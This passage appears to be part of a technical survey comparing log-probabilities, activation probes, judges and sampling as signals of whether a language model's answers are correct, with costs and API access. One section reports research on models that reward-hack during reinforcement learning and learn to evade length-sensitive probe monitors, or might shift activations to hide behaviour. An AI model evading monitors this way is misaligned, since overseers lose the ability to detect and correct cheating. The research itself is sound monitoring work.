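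The probes' largest advantage over the reward models was on creative writing rated by experts, where the probes were right 96% of the time and the reward models 11% to 15%. On two-way choices, a reward model that is right 11% of the time would be right 89% of the time if its rankings were reversed. The reward models therefore separated good writing from bad quite well but scored the bad writing higher, which a few labelled examples would be enough to reveal. Most of the 80-point gap comes from this reversal, which a probe avoids by learning from its labels which writing counts as better.

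Automatically optimising the prompt for GPT-5.4 narrowed the gap on some tasks, but the judge still trailed on the hardest creative and specialised ones. No method did much better than chance where the human raters disagreed with each other. Accuracy never exceeded 57% on cross-cultural preferences or on judgements of creativity from Chatbot Arena.

### Judgement or one dataset's labels?

A probe that agrees with people more often than the judge does may have recovered an assessment that the judge computed but didn't output. Alternatively, it may have learned the preferences of one dataset's raters, using the judge's activations as a detailed description of the text. Accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset can't distinguish between these explanations.

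On MT-Bench, the residual-stream probe agreed with the human labels 75.6% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 64.6% of the time. A probe can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by predicting the majority's answer. If each person gives the majority's answer 77% of the time, two people agree in 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65% of cases, but a probe that always predicts the majority's answer agrees with any one person in 77%. The probe may therefore have learned what the typical rater prefers, whether or not the judge shares that preference.

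Results on new datasets are more informative, and most are unfavorable to trained probes. When Mukherjee and Sitaram trained probes on other benchmarks and tested them on a new one, the probes beat the verdict on only one of eight benchmarks. Pooling training data from several datasets produced a gain of just 0.03. Transferring a probe to a new judge on the same benchmark worked somewhat better, with a gain of 0.08 on LLMBar but small losses on JudgeBench and RewardBench 2.

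In Maiya and colleagues' experiments, labels improved probes on the dataset that supplied them but usually made them worse on other datasets. They trained supervised and label-free probes for Llama 3.1 70B on one dataset and tested them on the others. On SummEval, the label-free probe had an F1 score of 0.76 whichever of the other five datasets it was trained on, while the supervised probe scored between 0.58 and 0.77, depending on the training data. The directions of the label-free probes were also similar across datasets, apart from their sign, while those of the supervised probes were mostly unrelated.

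The label-free results are the best evidence that judges have a general internal representation of which response is better and that their verdicts reflect it imperfectly. They don't show that the judge uses this direction to reach its verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram found no relation between how early they could change a judge's verdict and how much a probe improved on that verdict.

A supervised probe is best treated as a classifier for one kind of response and one group of raters. It can work very well when the judge has a consistent bias and the new responses resemble the labelled ones. Adding a second judge with its own probe does not replace testing the first probe on new data, because probes on different models can share errors, as Gorbett and colleagues found with false claims.

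## How are the signals used to check a model's answers as it writes them?

A judge usually grades a response after the model has finished it. Log-probabilities and activations are available earlier, so a system can use them to send a question to a different model, drop a bad reasoning step or abandon a failing attempt. It can also use them to pick one of several finished attempts. This is harder than choosing a model, which only requires predicting which questions are hard for each model, because attempts at the same question all share its difficulty and so predicting that difficulty doesn't help to rank them.

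### Before the answer begins

A router sends easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger model. Probes can predict from the prompt alone whether a model will succeed on trivia or programming problems. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a router for Qwen3-8B.

IntroLM adds a special token to the end of the prompt and trains a classifier on that token's activation. It also trains a small set of extra weights that affect only the added token:

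output = HW + (HΔW) ⊙ M

Here H holds the activations of all tokens, W is the model's original weight matrix and ΔW is the learned change. M is 1 at the added token and 0 everywhere else, so every other token passes through the original model. The answer's tokens cannot attend to the added token, so adding it does not change the answer.

The next table compares AUROCs for predicting whether Qwen3-8B will succeed. DeBERTa is a separate small model that reads only the prompt's text.

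| Predictor | General questions | HotpotQA | Chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.758 | 0.718 | 0.863 |
| Classifier on the last prompt token | 0.871 | 0.810 | – |
| IntroLM | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.901 |

A plain classifier on the last prompt token achieves 85% of IntroLM's lead over DeBERTa on general questions and 63% on HotpotQA, so IntroLM's added token matters mostly for long prompts. Part of the lead on HotpotQA may arise because DeBERTa doesn't see the whole prompt. Classifiers of its type usually read at most 512 tokens, and the prompts average about 1,500. The general questions combine three benchmarks of different difficulty, so a predictor could also score better by recognising which benchmark a question comes from.

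On average, at the same reliability, the IntroLM router made 30% fewer calls to Qwen3-32B than the DeBERTa router on general questions and 41% fewer on HotpotQA. Reliability here counts only the small model's failures. If a router keeps 70 of 100 questions on the small model and it gets 7 of those wrong, the router's reliability is 93%, even if the large model gets half of the other 30 wrong. The measure is reasonable for comparing routers, but it overstates how often users get a right answer, especially since questions an 8B model gets wrong are probably hard for a 32B model too.

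### Scoring each reasoning step

As a model reasons, a system can score each step and continue only from the best ones. In beam search, for example, it might keep five partial solutions, sample five next steps for each, score all 25 and keep the best five. The scores usually come from a process reward model, a separate language model trained to grade reasoning steps.

*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) replaces this second model with a probe of fewer than 10 million parameters. One version takes the hidden states from all layers as input. Another takes the logits of the top-ranked tokens and the attention weights on the five preceding tokens. In both, a small transformer processes the tokens, averages the results over a step and outputs the probability that the step is correct.

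The training data consist of about 32,000 solutions to maths problems. Either the much larger DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solutions labelled each step, using the reference answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, with ReProbe trained on that model's own labels. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve for finding incorrect steps. Random guessing would score roughly the share of steps that are incorrect.

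| Method | Maths | Planning and general knowledge | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Best untrained confidence score overall | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best process reward model overall (7B) | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| ReProbe, attention and logits | 0.461 | 0.618 | 0.559 |
| ReProbe, hidden states | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

On maths, ReProbe performs nearly as well as a model hundreds of times its size that was trained on 860,000 solutions. It leads overall because it does better on planning and general knowledge. Neither method was trained on those subjects, but process reward models are often specialised for maths, so they are a fairly weak baseline there. ReProbe was also trained on Qwen3-8B's own steps, an advantage the reward models lacked.

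The model's own labels worked slightly better than DeepSeek-R1's (0.604 against 0.582 for hidden states). The model could see the reference answers when labelling, so it wasn't finding its errors unaided.

The baselines don't include a step's position. Later steps often build on earlier mistakes, so a probe might do fairly well just by giving later steps lower scores.

### Stopping weak attempts

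A common method for hard maths problems is to sample many solutions and take the answer that appears most often. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepConf, which uses token probabilities to stop weak attempts early and weight the votes of the rest. DeepConf needs no probe or labelled answers.

At each position i, DeepConf takes the k most probable tokens and computes

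C_i = −(1/k) Σ_j ln P_i(j)

This is the score that did poorly at detecting sycophantic proofs in *BrokenMath*. It is high when one token has most of the probability. DeepConf averages C over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each attempt by its lowest window. Suppose an attempt has 20,000 tokens, all with a confidence of 12 except for one stretch of 2,048 tokens with a confidence of 6. The average over the whole attempt is still 11.4, but the lowest window averages 6.

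For each new problem, the procedure is as follows:

1. Generate 16 complete attempts and record the lowest window of each.
2. Set a threshold that the best 10% of these attempts would pass. (A more cautious version uses the best 90%.)
3. Start further attempts, and stop each one as soon as its current window falls below the threshold.
4. Add up the confidence behind each answer. Finish when one answer has 95% of the total, or after 512 attempts.

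With only 16 attempts to set it, the strict threshold depends on the best one or two. These are the results for the strict version on two competitions from 2025, compared with a plain vote among 512 attempts:

| Model | Competition | Plain vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME | 82.3% | 86.4% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | HMMT | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME | 80.1% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
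| Qwen3-32B | HMMT | 63.4% | 64.5% | 43.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | HMMT | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

The savings are large, but only some of them come from detecting weak attempts. DeepConf could also finish early once the answers agreed, while the plain vote always used 512 attempts. A system could apply an agreement rule without any confidence score. When Fu and colleagues compared the methods at equal accuracy on DeepSeek-8B, the strict version of DeepConf still used 62.9% fewer tokens on average.

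The accuracy gains are less certain. Each competition has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points. The best-known result, 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME, came from a version that ranked finished attempts by the confidence of their last 2,048 tokens. The plain vote got 97.0%, so the improvement is about one problem. The same version lowered the model's accuracy on HMMT from 92.9% to 88.9%, because keeping only the most confident attempts also keeps confident errors.

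### Confidence or length?

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested whether DeepConf's score detects anything beyond the length of an attempt. The test used 16 attempts at each of 500 maths problems by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. These are the AUROCs:

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
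| Shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Preferring short attempts worked at least as well as DeepConf's score, and the score was no better than guessing after Mallappa removed the effect of length. One reason is that a long attempt has more windows, so the confidence of its lowest window tends to be lower even if the reasoning is no worse. Confidence also drifts slowly, and averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't smooth that drift away. When Mallappa extended the part being scored from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens within the same MATH500 attempts, the lowest window's confidence fell by 0.74. It fell by only 0.15 after the tokens were shuffled, which removes the drift.

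Early stopping had no advantage over sampling fewer attempts, the simplest way to save tokens. At half the full token count on MATH500, sampling fewer attempts gave 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule gave 88.4%. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other.

This doesn't refute Fu and colleagues, who used larger models and harder problems. In Mallappa's data, 44% of the MATH500 answers and 75% of the GSM8K answers were shorter than a single window, so DeepConf had little chance to detect a local lapse. But the main comparisons for DeepConf are with a plain vote, not a rule that favours short attempts, so length could explain part of its gains too. It is worth testing DeepConf against both alternatives before adopting it.

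### Picking from finished attempts

Suppose that a model solves a problem four times and a verifier gives each attempt a score:

| Attempt | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | 0.35 |
| B | 42 | 0.30 |
| C | 42 | 0.20 |
| D | 17 | 0.90 |

The answer 42 wins a plain vote by three to one. A weighted vote adds the scores for each answer, giving 0.85 for 42 and 0.90 for 17, so 17 wins. Best-of-four selects the answer with the highest single score, which is also 17. If attempt C had scored 0.30, the total for 42 would have been 0.95 and it would have won the weighted vote, but best-of-four would still have selected 17. Best-of-four is therefore more vulnerable to one wrong answer with a high score.

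Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, found this weakness in practice. Their verifier, LiLaVe, uses decision trees to score hidden states from five layers of Llama 3.1 8B at each of the last 16 tokens, then averages the 80 scores. For each benchmark, they trained it on about 5,000 answers, labelled only by whether the final result was right.

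LiLaVe had an AUROC of 0.88 on MATH500 and 0.86 on GSM8K, compared with 0.67 and 0.78 for the log-probabilities of the last tokens. Two outcome reward models, which grade whole solutions instead of steps, scored 0.79 and 0.90 on MATH500 and 0.81 and 0.88 on GSM8K. Both reward models are 8-billion-parameter language models trained on more than 250,000 examples.

Weighted voting with LiLaVe beat plain voting on all four datasets tested, by the most on MATH. On the two sets of school maths problems, the gain was slight and shrank with more attempts. Best-of-n did worse than weighted voting and, with many attempts, worse than plain voting. More attempts give the verifier more chances to score a wrong answer highly. The AUROCs pool answers to different questions, so they may partly reflect how well LiLaVe detects hard questions.

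A score that only detects hard questions can still help decide when to do more work on an answer. Piotrowski and colleagues generated one answer, accepted it if its score was high, and otherwise sampled more answers and took a vote. When the total number of samples was small, this was more accurate than voting on every question. They also used the score to decide when to ask the model to correct itself. Asking only when the score was low improved accuracy, whereas asking every time lowered it by 15 to 30 points because the model changed many right answers. The best cut-off ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across four datasets, so it needs tuning for each task.

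### Reading the whole attempt

LiLaVe reads only the end of a solution. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) presents Gnosis, which reads the final-layer hidden states of all tokens and the attention maps of all heads. Gnosis compresses these to a fixed size and feeds them to a network of about 5 million parameters, so its own computation doesn't grow with the length of the answer. The training labels again come from comparing final answers with reference answers, for about 14,000 maths problems and 40,000 trivia questions.

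On competition maths, Gnosis had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.96 for three Qwen3 models. For gpt-oss-20b, its AUROC was 0.85, lower than the 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. On new TriviaQA questions, AUROCs across the same four models ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 for Gnosis, 0.74 to 0.90 for Gemini and 0.67 to 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Gnosis had trained on other TriviaQA questions. The Skywork model learned from preferences between responses and does not grade steps, so these results don't show how Gnosis compares with process reward models.

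On TriviaQA, it beat token entropy by 0.23 for Qwen3-1.7B (0.87 against 0.64) but by only 0.04 for gpt-oss-20b (0.83 against 0.79). For Qwen3-1.7B, it also beat a probe on the final answer token by 0.09 to 0.16 across the three kinds of question, so reading the whole attempt helps. However, none of the baselines uses answer length, and wrong solutions to maths problems are often longer.

Gnosis can also score unfinished answers. With only the first 40% of a maths solution, it did as well as the reward model and the final-token probe did with the full text. A system could use these scores to stop generation early, but much of the early signal may reflect the problem's difficulty. In that case, a low score is a reason to switch to a stronger model, because starting again with the same one would probably fail too.

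A Gnosis network trained on Qwen3-1.7B scored a larger Qwen3 model's maths answers with an AUROC of 0.93, close to the 0.96 of a network trained on the larger model. This agrees with Ashuach and colleagues, who found that a model's own activations have no consistent advantage over another model's in maths.

### Combining the signals without training a probe

Circe, from Miao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Circe*, combines three scores with fixed formulas. The output-side part is likelihood confidence:

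LC = 1 / (1 + average negative log-probability per token)

For "Canberra", with an average log-probability of −0.164, LC is 0.86.

The other two parts use activations. In each layer, attention adds an update a to the residual stream h, and a feed-forward network F then processes each token separately. Circe runs the feed-forward network with and without the attention update and takes the difference:

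Δm = F(h + a) − F(h)

It then measures how closely the direction of Δm matches that of the attention updates from up to four layers earlier. Miao and colleagues use the name component interaction consistency (CIC) for the average cosine similarity, and suggest that a high value reflects more coherent processing. The remaining score, representation geometry (RG), rises when the residual stream moves further from layer to layer relative to its overall movement, and falls when the stream changes direction more.

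After rescaling CIC and RG, the combined score is

score = (1 − λ)[α·CIC + (1 − α)·RG] + λ·LC

The table shows what each part contributes, averaged over six benchmarks and five models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| LC | 0.595 |
| CIC | 0.659 |
| RG | 0.662 |
| CIC and RG | 0.689 |
| CIC and LC | 0.692 |
| RG and LC | 0.697 |
| All three | 0.718 |

Likelihood is the weakest signal alone, but removing it from the full score lowers the AUROC the most (by 0.029, compared with 0.020 for CIC and 0.026 for RG). The three signals therefore make partly different errors. Adding the two internal signals, CIC and RG, to likelihood raises the AUROC by 0.122. This is a large gain, but over a weak baseline, since average likelihood doesn't include the answer's length, its wording or agreement between samples.

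Circe is "training-free" only in that it has no probe to train. Miao and colleagues used a labelled fifth of each benchmark to choose α and λ for each subject. The chosen α was 0.07 for reasoning and 0.96 for knowledge, so the formula relies almost entirely on RG for reasoning and on CIC for knowledge. A user with a new kind of task would need labels to choose between the two.

### Finding where the reasoning failed

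If a probe could find the step that ruined a solution, a system could restart from just before it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this on hard maths problems with the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3.

Researchers treated detecting a wrong final answer and locating the failing step as separate tasks. For detection, a probe had an AUROC of 0.81 on both the 4B and 8B models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model checked or revised its work, reached 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 minimum the researchers had set in advance. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve detection.

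To locate the failing step, they sampled several continuations from different points in each wrong solution. They defined the failing step as the first step after which the success rate stayed at or below 10%. Some solutions have no such step, because the problem was too hard for the model from the start or because the model could still have recovered at every point checked.

The probe was worst at flagging the errors where going back would help most. At a cut-off of 0.5, it accepted 81% of the 8B model's solutions that one step had ruined, compared with 47% of those that stayed recoverable throughout. A probe with a different design and different training labels used the same activations but accepted a smaller share of the ruined solutions than of the recoverable ones, so the activations alone don't determine the pattern.

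No single probe located the failing step better than a rule based only on the solution's length. Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model, so the rule always picks a late step. A probe trained to find the failing step in the 4B model's solutions came close to this rule but didn't beat it in any of ten runs on the same 2,289 solutions. The two disagreed on about a third of the solutions, about equally in each direction. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only a probe that estimates the chance of recovery, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs.

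The information may still be in the activations. The average of five of the 4B probes beat the length rule under one of two training settings. The labels are also noisy, since each success rate comes from only 4 to 16 continuations. For about half of the solutions, the activation stored for the final step came from an earlier step.

ReProbe's success at grading steps is consistent with this result, because a model can make a wrong step and correct it later. For now, a system has to sample continuations to find the right place to go back to, which takes far more compute than running a probe.

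### When the score becomes a reward

A developer can also use a probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that score highly. This can exploit the probe's errors much more than best-of-n, which chooses among finished answers, because training can teach the model to produce responses that the probe wrongly scores highly. Best-of-n can only select such responses if they happen to be among the answers.

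*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to train a model to retract or correct its own false claims. The reward multiplies a probe's score by a language model's ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so an unreadable correction earns little even if the probe scores it highly. Most of the reduction in hallucinations came from the system of corrections, and much less from the model making fewer false claims in its first attempt. The paper credits 10% of the reduction to fewer false claims, 35% to placing corrections in the text and 13% to the corrections themselves, but these add up to 58%, so they are probably percentages of the original hallucinations.

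During training, a model can also come to evade a probe that depends on surface features. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes early experiments with simple probes meant to detect when a model earned reward by cheating on its task. Probes on the last token or on an average over all tokens were very sensitive to response length, and the model easily evaded them as its responses grew longer during training. The researchers switched to a probe that learns which tokens to focus on and was less affected by length.

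A model trained against a probe might keep its behaviour but shift its activations so that the probe no longer detects it. *Drop the Act* (2026) checked for this after using a probe to discourage models from continuing to reason for show once they had settled on an answer. On programming problems, the original probe still separated such reasoning from genuine reasoning perfectly in the trained Llama-8B model (AUROC 1.000). The paper interprets this as evidence that the model had changed its behaviour rather than hidden it from the probe.

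AUROC alone can't establish that, because it would stay at 1.000 even if training lowered every score equally and more bad responses passed a fixed cut-off. Better evidence is that this kind of reasoning also became less common when measured without the probe, by forcing the model to answer early to see whether it had already decided. Any developer who trains against a probe needs an independent measure like this, because the probe's scores will improve whether the model gets better or learns to evade the probe.

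## What does each signal require in access, labels, computing and upkeep?

A model's developer has its weights and so can train it against a probe. Most users of commercial models can't read activations, and as of late 2026 many can't get log-probabilities either.

### What commercial providers return

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they turn off the model's reasoning by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so developers can't get log-probabilities from them.

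OpenAI's *Create chat completion* specifies that, where the option exists, a request can ask for up to 20 alternative tokens at each position. A token outside the 20 most probable gets the placeholder −9999 instead of its real log-probability. Evaluators need to catch these placeholders before averaging, because a single one lowers the average over a 500-token answer by about 20. The real value is at most ln(1/21), or −3.04, because at least 20 other tokens were at least as probable. The log-probability of the twentieth alternative gives a tighter upper limit.

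Turning reasoning off also means that the probabilities describe the model's direct answer, which may differ from the one it would give after reasoning. For short final answers, losing a reasoning model's probabilities may not matter much, since they were the worst of the three confidence signals that Xi and colleagues compared. But methods like DeepConf, which score the reasoning itself, can't work without them.

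The documented options don't always work. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off, but at first, asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternative tokens caused a server error.

Google has also become more restrictive about log-probabilities. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. The documentation for LangChain, a library for connecting software to language models, lists a range of 1 to 20 alternative tokens. But in a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. A reply in the thread confirmed that the change was intentional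 for all 3.X models.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude 3 as a closed model on which methods that need token probabilities don't work. It makes the same claim about GPT-4, which is too strong, since OpenAI has returned log-probabilities for GPT-4o. Anyone using a newer Claude model should plan for text-only access unless Anthropic's current documentation describes more.

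### Why a provider might withhold probabilities

Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, but probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does. The full next-token distribution encodes the vector that enters the output matrix. If someone collects distributions from many prompts and subtracts a reference token's log-probability from every log-probability in each distribution, the results lie in a space with no more dimensions than that vector. Counting those dimensions can therefore reveal the model's width.

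Distributions can also reveal a hidden prompt, which Nazir and colleagues designed their method to recover. Distributions also make a model easier to copy, because a student model learns more from weighted alternatives at each position than from the chosen token alone. Returning only 20 alternatives per position makes all this harder. One position then gives only 19 equations, far too few to solve for a vector of 4,096 numbers.

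A user in another OpenAI forum thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, suggested that log-probabilities also expose how much a model's behaviour varies between identical requests. The user was speculating about OpenAI's motives, but Thelwall and Yang did find such variation when they repeated queries to GPT-4o mini.

### What the host of a model can read

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary and read activations at every layer. A laboratory can do the same with its own closed models. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, tested whether the company's models could predict from a question alone whether they would answer it correctly.

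However, serving software may not make activations easy to collect. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has had a built-in way to save them since version 0.18.0. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the host can choose which layers to save but gets activations only for prompt tokens. To read activations for an answer, the host has to resubmit the question and answer together as a new prompt.

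vLLM saves the last layer's output without the final normalisation, according to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, so anyone applying the logit lens has to add that step. Schmitt-Ulms mentions small mismatches between activations from vLLM and those from Transformers, a library often used to collect them, so it is safer to train a probe on activations from the software that will run it. IBM Research's *vLLM Hook*, a separate plug-in, lets users program the internal states of models running on vLLM.

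### Computing needed to check a 500-token answer

A common approximation for the computing a model needs is

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters reads a 100-token question and writes a 500-token answer. Each token takes about 16 billion operations, so writing the answer takes 8 trillion. The table shows how much computing each check adds. The judge reads the question, the answer and 200 tokens of instructions, then writes a 10-token verdict.

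| Check | Extra operations | Compared with writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average of stored log-probabilities | about 500 | practically nothing |
| Linear probe on one stored activation | about 8,000 | a billionth |
| Ten extra samples | 80 trillion | 10 times |
| Judge with 8 billion parameters | 13 trillion | 1.6 times |
| Judge with 70 billion parameters | 113 trillion | 14 times |

Running time isn't exactly proportional to the number of operations. A model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one at a time, so a judge that mostly reads is faster than one would expect from the table. P(True) is similar to a judge call by the same model, since it needs one extra generation per answer, as Bouchard and colleagues point out.

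Semantic entropy also requires comparing the samples. Ten samples make 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes up to 90 runs of a small language model. Two 500-token answers together are too long for a model like DeBERTa, so comparing them requires a larger model or splitting the answers into separate claims.

The probe takes very little compute only if the activation is already available. With vLLM's built-in method, the host has to run all 600 tokens through the model again, which takes 9.6 trillion operations, more than generating the answer took. A probe that uses only an activation from the question avoids this second pass because vLLM can save that activation when it first processes the prompt.

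Training a probe also takes computing, but only once. Generating 2,560 training answers of 500 tokens each takes as many operations as drawing ten extra samples for each of 256 answers. A service that checks thousands of answers a day with a probe instead of extra samples would soon save more computing than the training used.

For a closed model, the relevant figure is the price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The model always reasons, and OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens. With 2,000 reasoning tokens per reply, ten more answers to the example question would cost $1.26 and a judge call $0.11. Without reasoning tokens, the ten answers would cost $0.26 and the judge call less than $0.01.

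### Storing the signals

At 16-bit precision, each number takes two bytes, so an activation with 4,096 numbers takes 8,192 bytes. The next table gives the storage for 500-token answers from a model with 32 layers. Its figures use four bytes for each log-probability and another four to identify each alternative token.

| Stored data | One answer | A million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of each chosen token | 2 kB | 2 GB |
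| Twenty alternatives per position | 80 kB | 80 GB |
| One activation from one layer | 8 kB | 8 GB |
| All tokens, one layer | 4.1 MB | 4.1 TB |
| All tokens, all layers | 131 MB | 131 TB |

A single activation takes less space than the 20 alternatives, but storing all activations quickly becomes impractical. Schmitt-Ulms calculates that activations from four layers take up 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. vLLM therefore saves activations to a file instead of sending them back with the reply.

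Developers can avoid storing most activations by comparing layers only on the training data. Saving the last token's activation at all 32 layers for 2,560 answers takes 0.67 GB. Once developers have chosen a layer, the live system needs only one activation per answer and can delete it after scoring.

### How many labels?

Log-probabilities can rank answers without any labels. The label budgets for trained methods vary enormously:

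| Method | Labelled examples |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues' correctness direction | 50 |
| Threshold for divergent tokens (Li and colleagues) | 100 per model family |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram's lens probe, in the test with a fixed budget | 256 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probe | 160 to 2,560 |
| LiLaVe | about 5,000 per benchmark |
| Xi and colleagues' confidence probe | 10,000 |
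| ReProbe | about 32,000 solutions |
| Gnosis | about 54,000 |

Most of these label counts are what the researchers happened to use, and fewer labels might have worked. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did vary the number and found that larger models needed fewer examples. The simplest probes can use small samples because they only estimate two averages, whereas ReProbe and Gnosis fit millions of parameters.

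The number of wrong answers in a graded sample can matter more than the sample's total size. If a model is right 95% of the time, 50 graded answers contain only two or three errors, and 2,560 contain about 128. Developers of accurate models may have to look for harder questions to get enough errors.

Some labels also take much less work to collect than others. A program can grade trivia or maths answers against a reference, whereas Haldar and colleagues used ratings from three experts for each summary.

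Log-probabilities need fewer training labels than probes, but both need equally large labelled test sets to show that they work as filters. Suppose an evaluator accepts answers that score above a cut-off and finds that 95% of them are right. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 100 accepted answers and 1.4 with 1,000.

### When the model or the questions change

A probe's weights apply to particular coordinates at one layer of one model. In a different model, the same coordinates mean something else, and the probe won't run if the activation vector has a different length. Reusing the probe on an updated version of the same model is more dangerous, because it still produces plausible scores with no sign that they might be wrong.

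Refitting a probe after the model changes repeats most of the original procedure. The questions and reference answers can be reused, but the new model's answers need new grades. The amount of information a probe can read varies widely between models, so it's also worth checking again that the probe adds anything to log-probabilities. New kinds of questions may require a new probe even if the model hasn't changed.

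After a model update, log-probabilities don't need refitting, but any cut-off or temperature applied to them does. For example, post-training made GPT-4's calibration much worse, so a cut-off set before post-training would have accepted too many wrong answers afterwards. Thresholds for semantic entropy and judges' scores also need checking after an update.

Users of a hosted model can also lose access to log-probabilities. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that log-probabilities for two Gemini previews had stopped working that day. On 14 January 2027, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which can both return log-probabilities. It has also deprecated the "system fingerprint", a code that helped users notice changes to a model's backend configuration.

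Evaluators can watch for such changes by regularly sending the same short questions and comparing the log-probabilities with earlier ones, allowing for the normal variation between identical requests. Whoever hosts an open-weight model decides when to replace it, which makes a probe much easier to maintain.

### Substitutes when access is missing

Signals that need only text can be as good as those that need more access. Ou and colleagues compared 21 ways of estimating uncertainty on trivia, school maths and code, using five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The two best overall, Deg and EigV, need only the text of several sampled answers. Deg measures how similar the answers are, and EigV estimates how many distinct groups they form. Like semantic entropy, both require extra samples and miss errors that the model repeats.

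An evaluator who has labels for the closed model's answers can train a probe on an open model's activations instead. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests on open models, this lowered the overall AUROC by at most about 0.02, but the probes were close to guessing on factual questions that only one of the two models got right. The loss could be larger if the closed model is much more capable than the open one, because the two would disagree more often.

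Two outside models can also score the text directly by counting divergent tokens, a method from Li and colleagues. This assumes that divergence predicts errors in much the same way for all models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the count was better calibrated than stated confidence but often worse at ranking answers.

Cui and colleagues instead train a small open model, or proxy, to imitate the closed one. They sample several responses to each prompt from the closed model and keep those that agree most in meaning. They then train the proxy to reproduce these responses and a second network to distinguish the proxy's text from the closed model's. To check a new answer, the evaluator runs the closed model's text through the proxy and reads the proxy's logits.

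Their score treats the K largest logits at each position as amounts of evidence α, with negative values set to zero. One part of the score is like entropy and measures how evenly the evidence is spread. The other measures how little evidence there is in total:

EU = K / Σ (α_k + 1)

With two tokens, evidence of 9 and 1 gives an uncertainty of 2/12 ≈ 0.17, while evidence of 0.9 and 0.1, in the same proportions, gives 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The method multiplies the two parts at each token and averages the result over the least reliable tokens.

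Cui and colleagues argue that ordinary probabilities discard this information about the total. They are right, because adding the same amount to every logit changes the total without changing any token's probability. For the same reason, next-token training doesn't directly determine the total, so whether it tracks knowledge has to be tested.

A proxy 1% the size of the closed model can give useful scores, and the method improved AUROC by an average of 18.2% over the strongest text-only baselines on biomedical questions, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. This comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy the proxy loses relative to the closed model's own probabilities or activations. A proxy needs retraining when the closed model changes, and it may score a correct but obscure fact as doubtful if it hasn't learned that fact.

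### Matching the signal to the situation

| Situation | Suitable signal | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Closed reasoning model, few answers to check | Agreement between samples, or a judge | Extra calls for every answer |
| Closed reasoning model, many answers to check | Probe on an open model, or a trained proxy | Graded answers for the probe, sampled responses for the proxy |
| Closed model with reasoning off | Log-probabilities, where the provider returns them | A labelled sample to set the cut-off |
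| Open-weight model, no labels | Log-probabilities, with extra samples for important answers | Computing for the samples |
| Open-weight model, stable task, hundreds of labels or more | Log-probabilities combined with a linear probe | Software that saves activations |
| Choosing a model before any answer exists | Question-only probe | Graded answers from the model that may receive the question |
| Model that changes often | Log-probabilities, samples or a judge | A new cut-off after each change |
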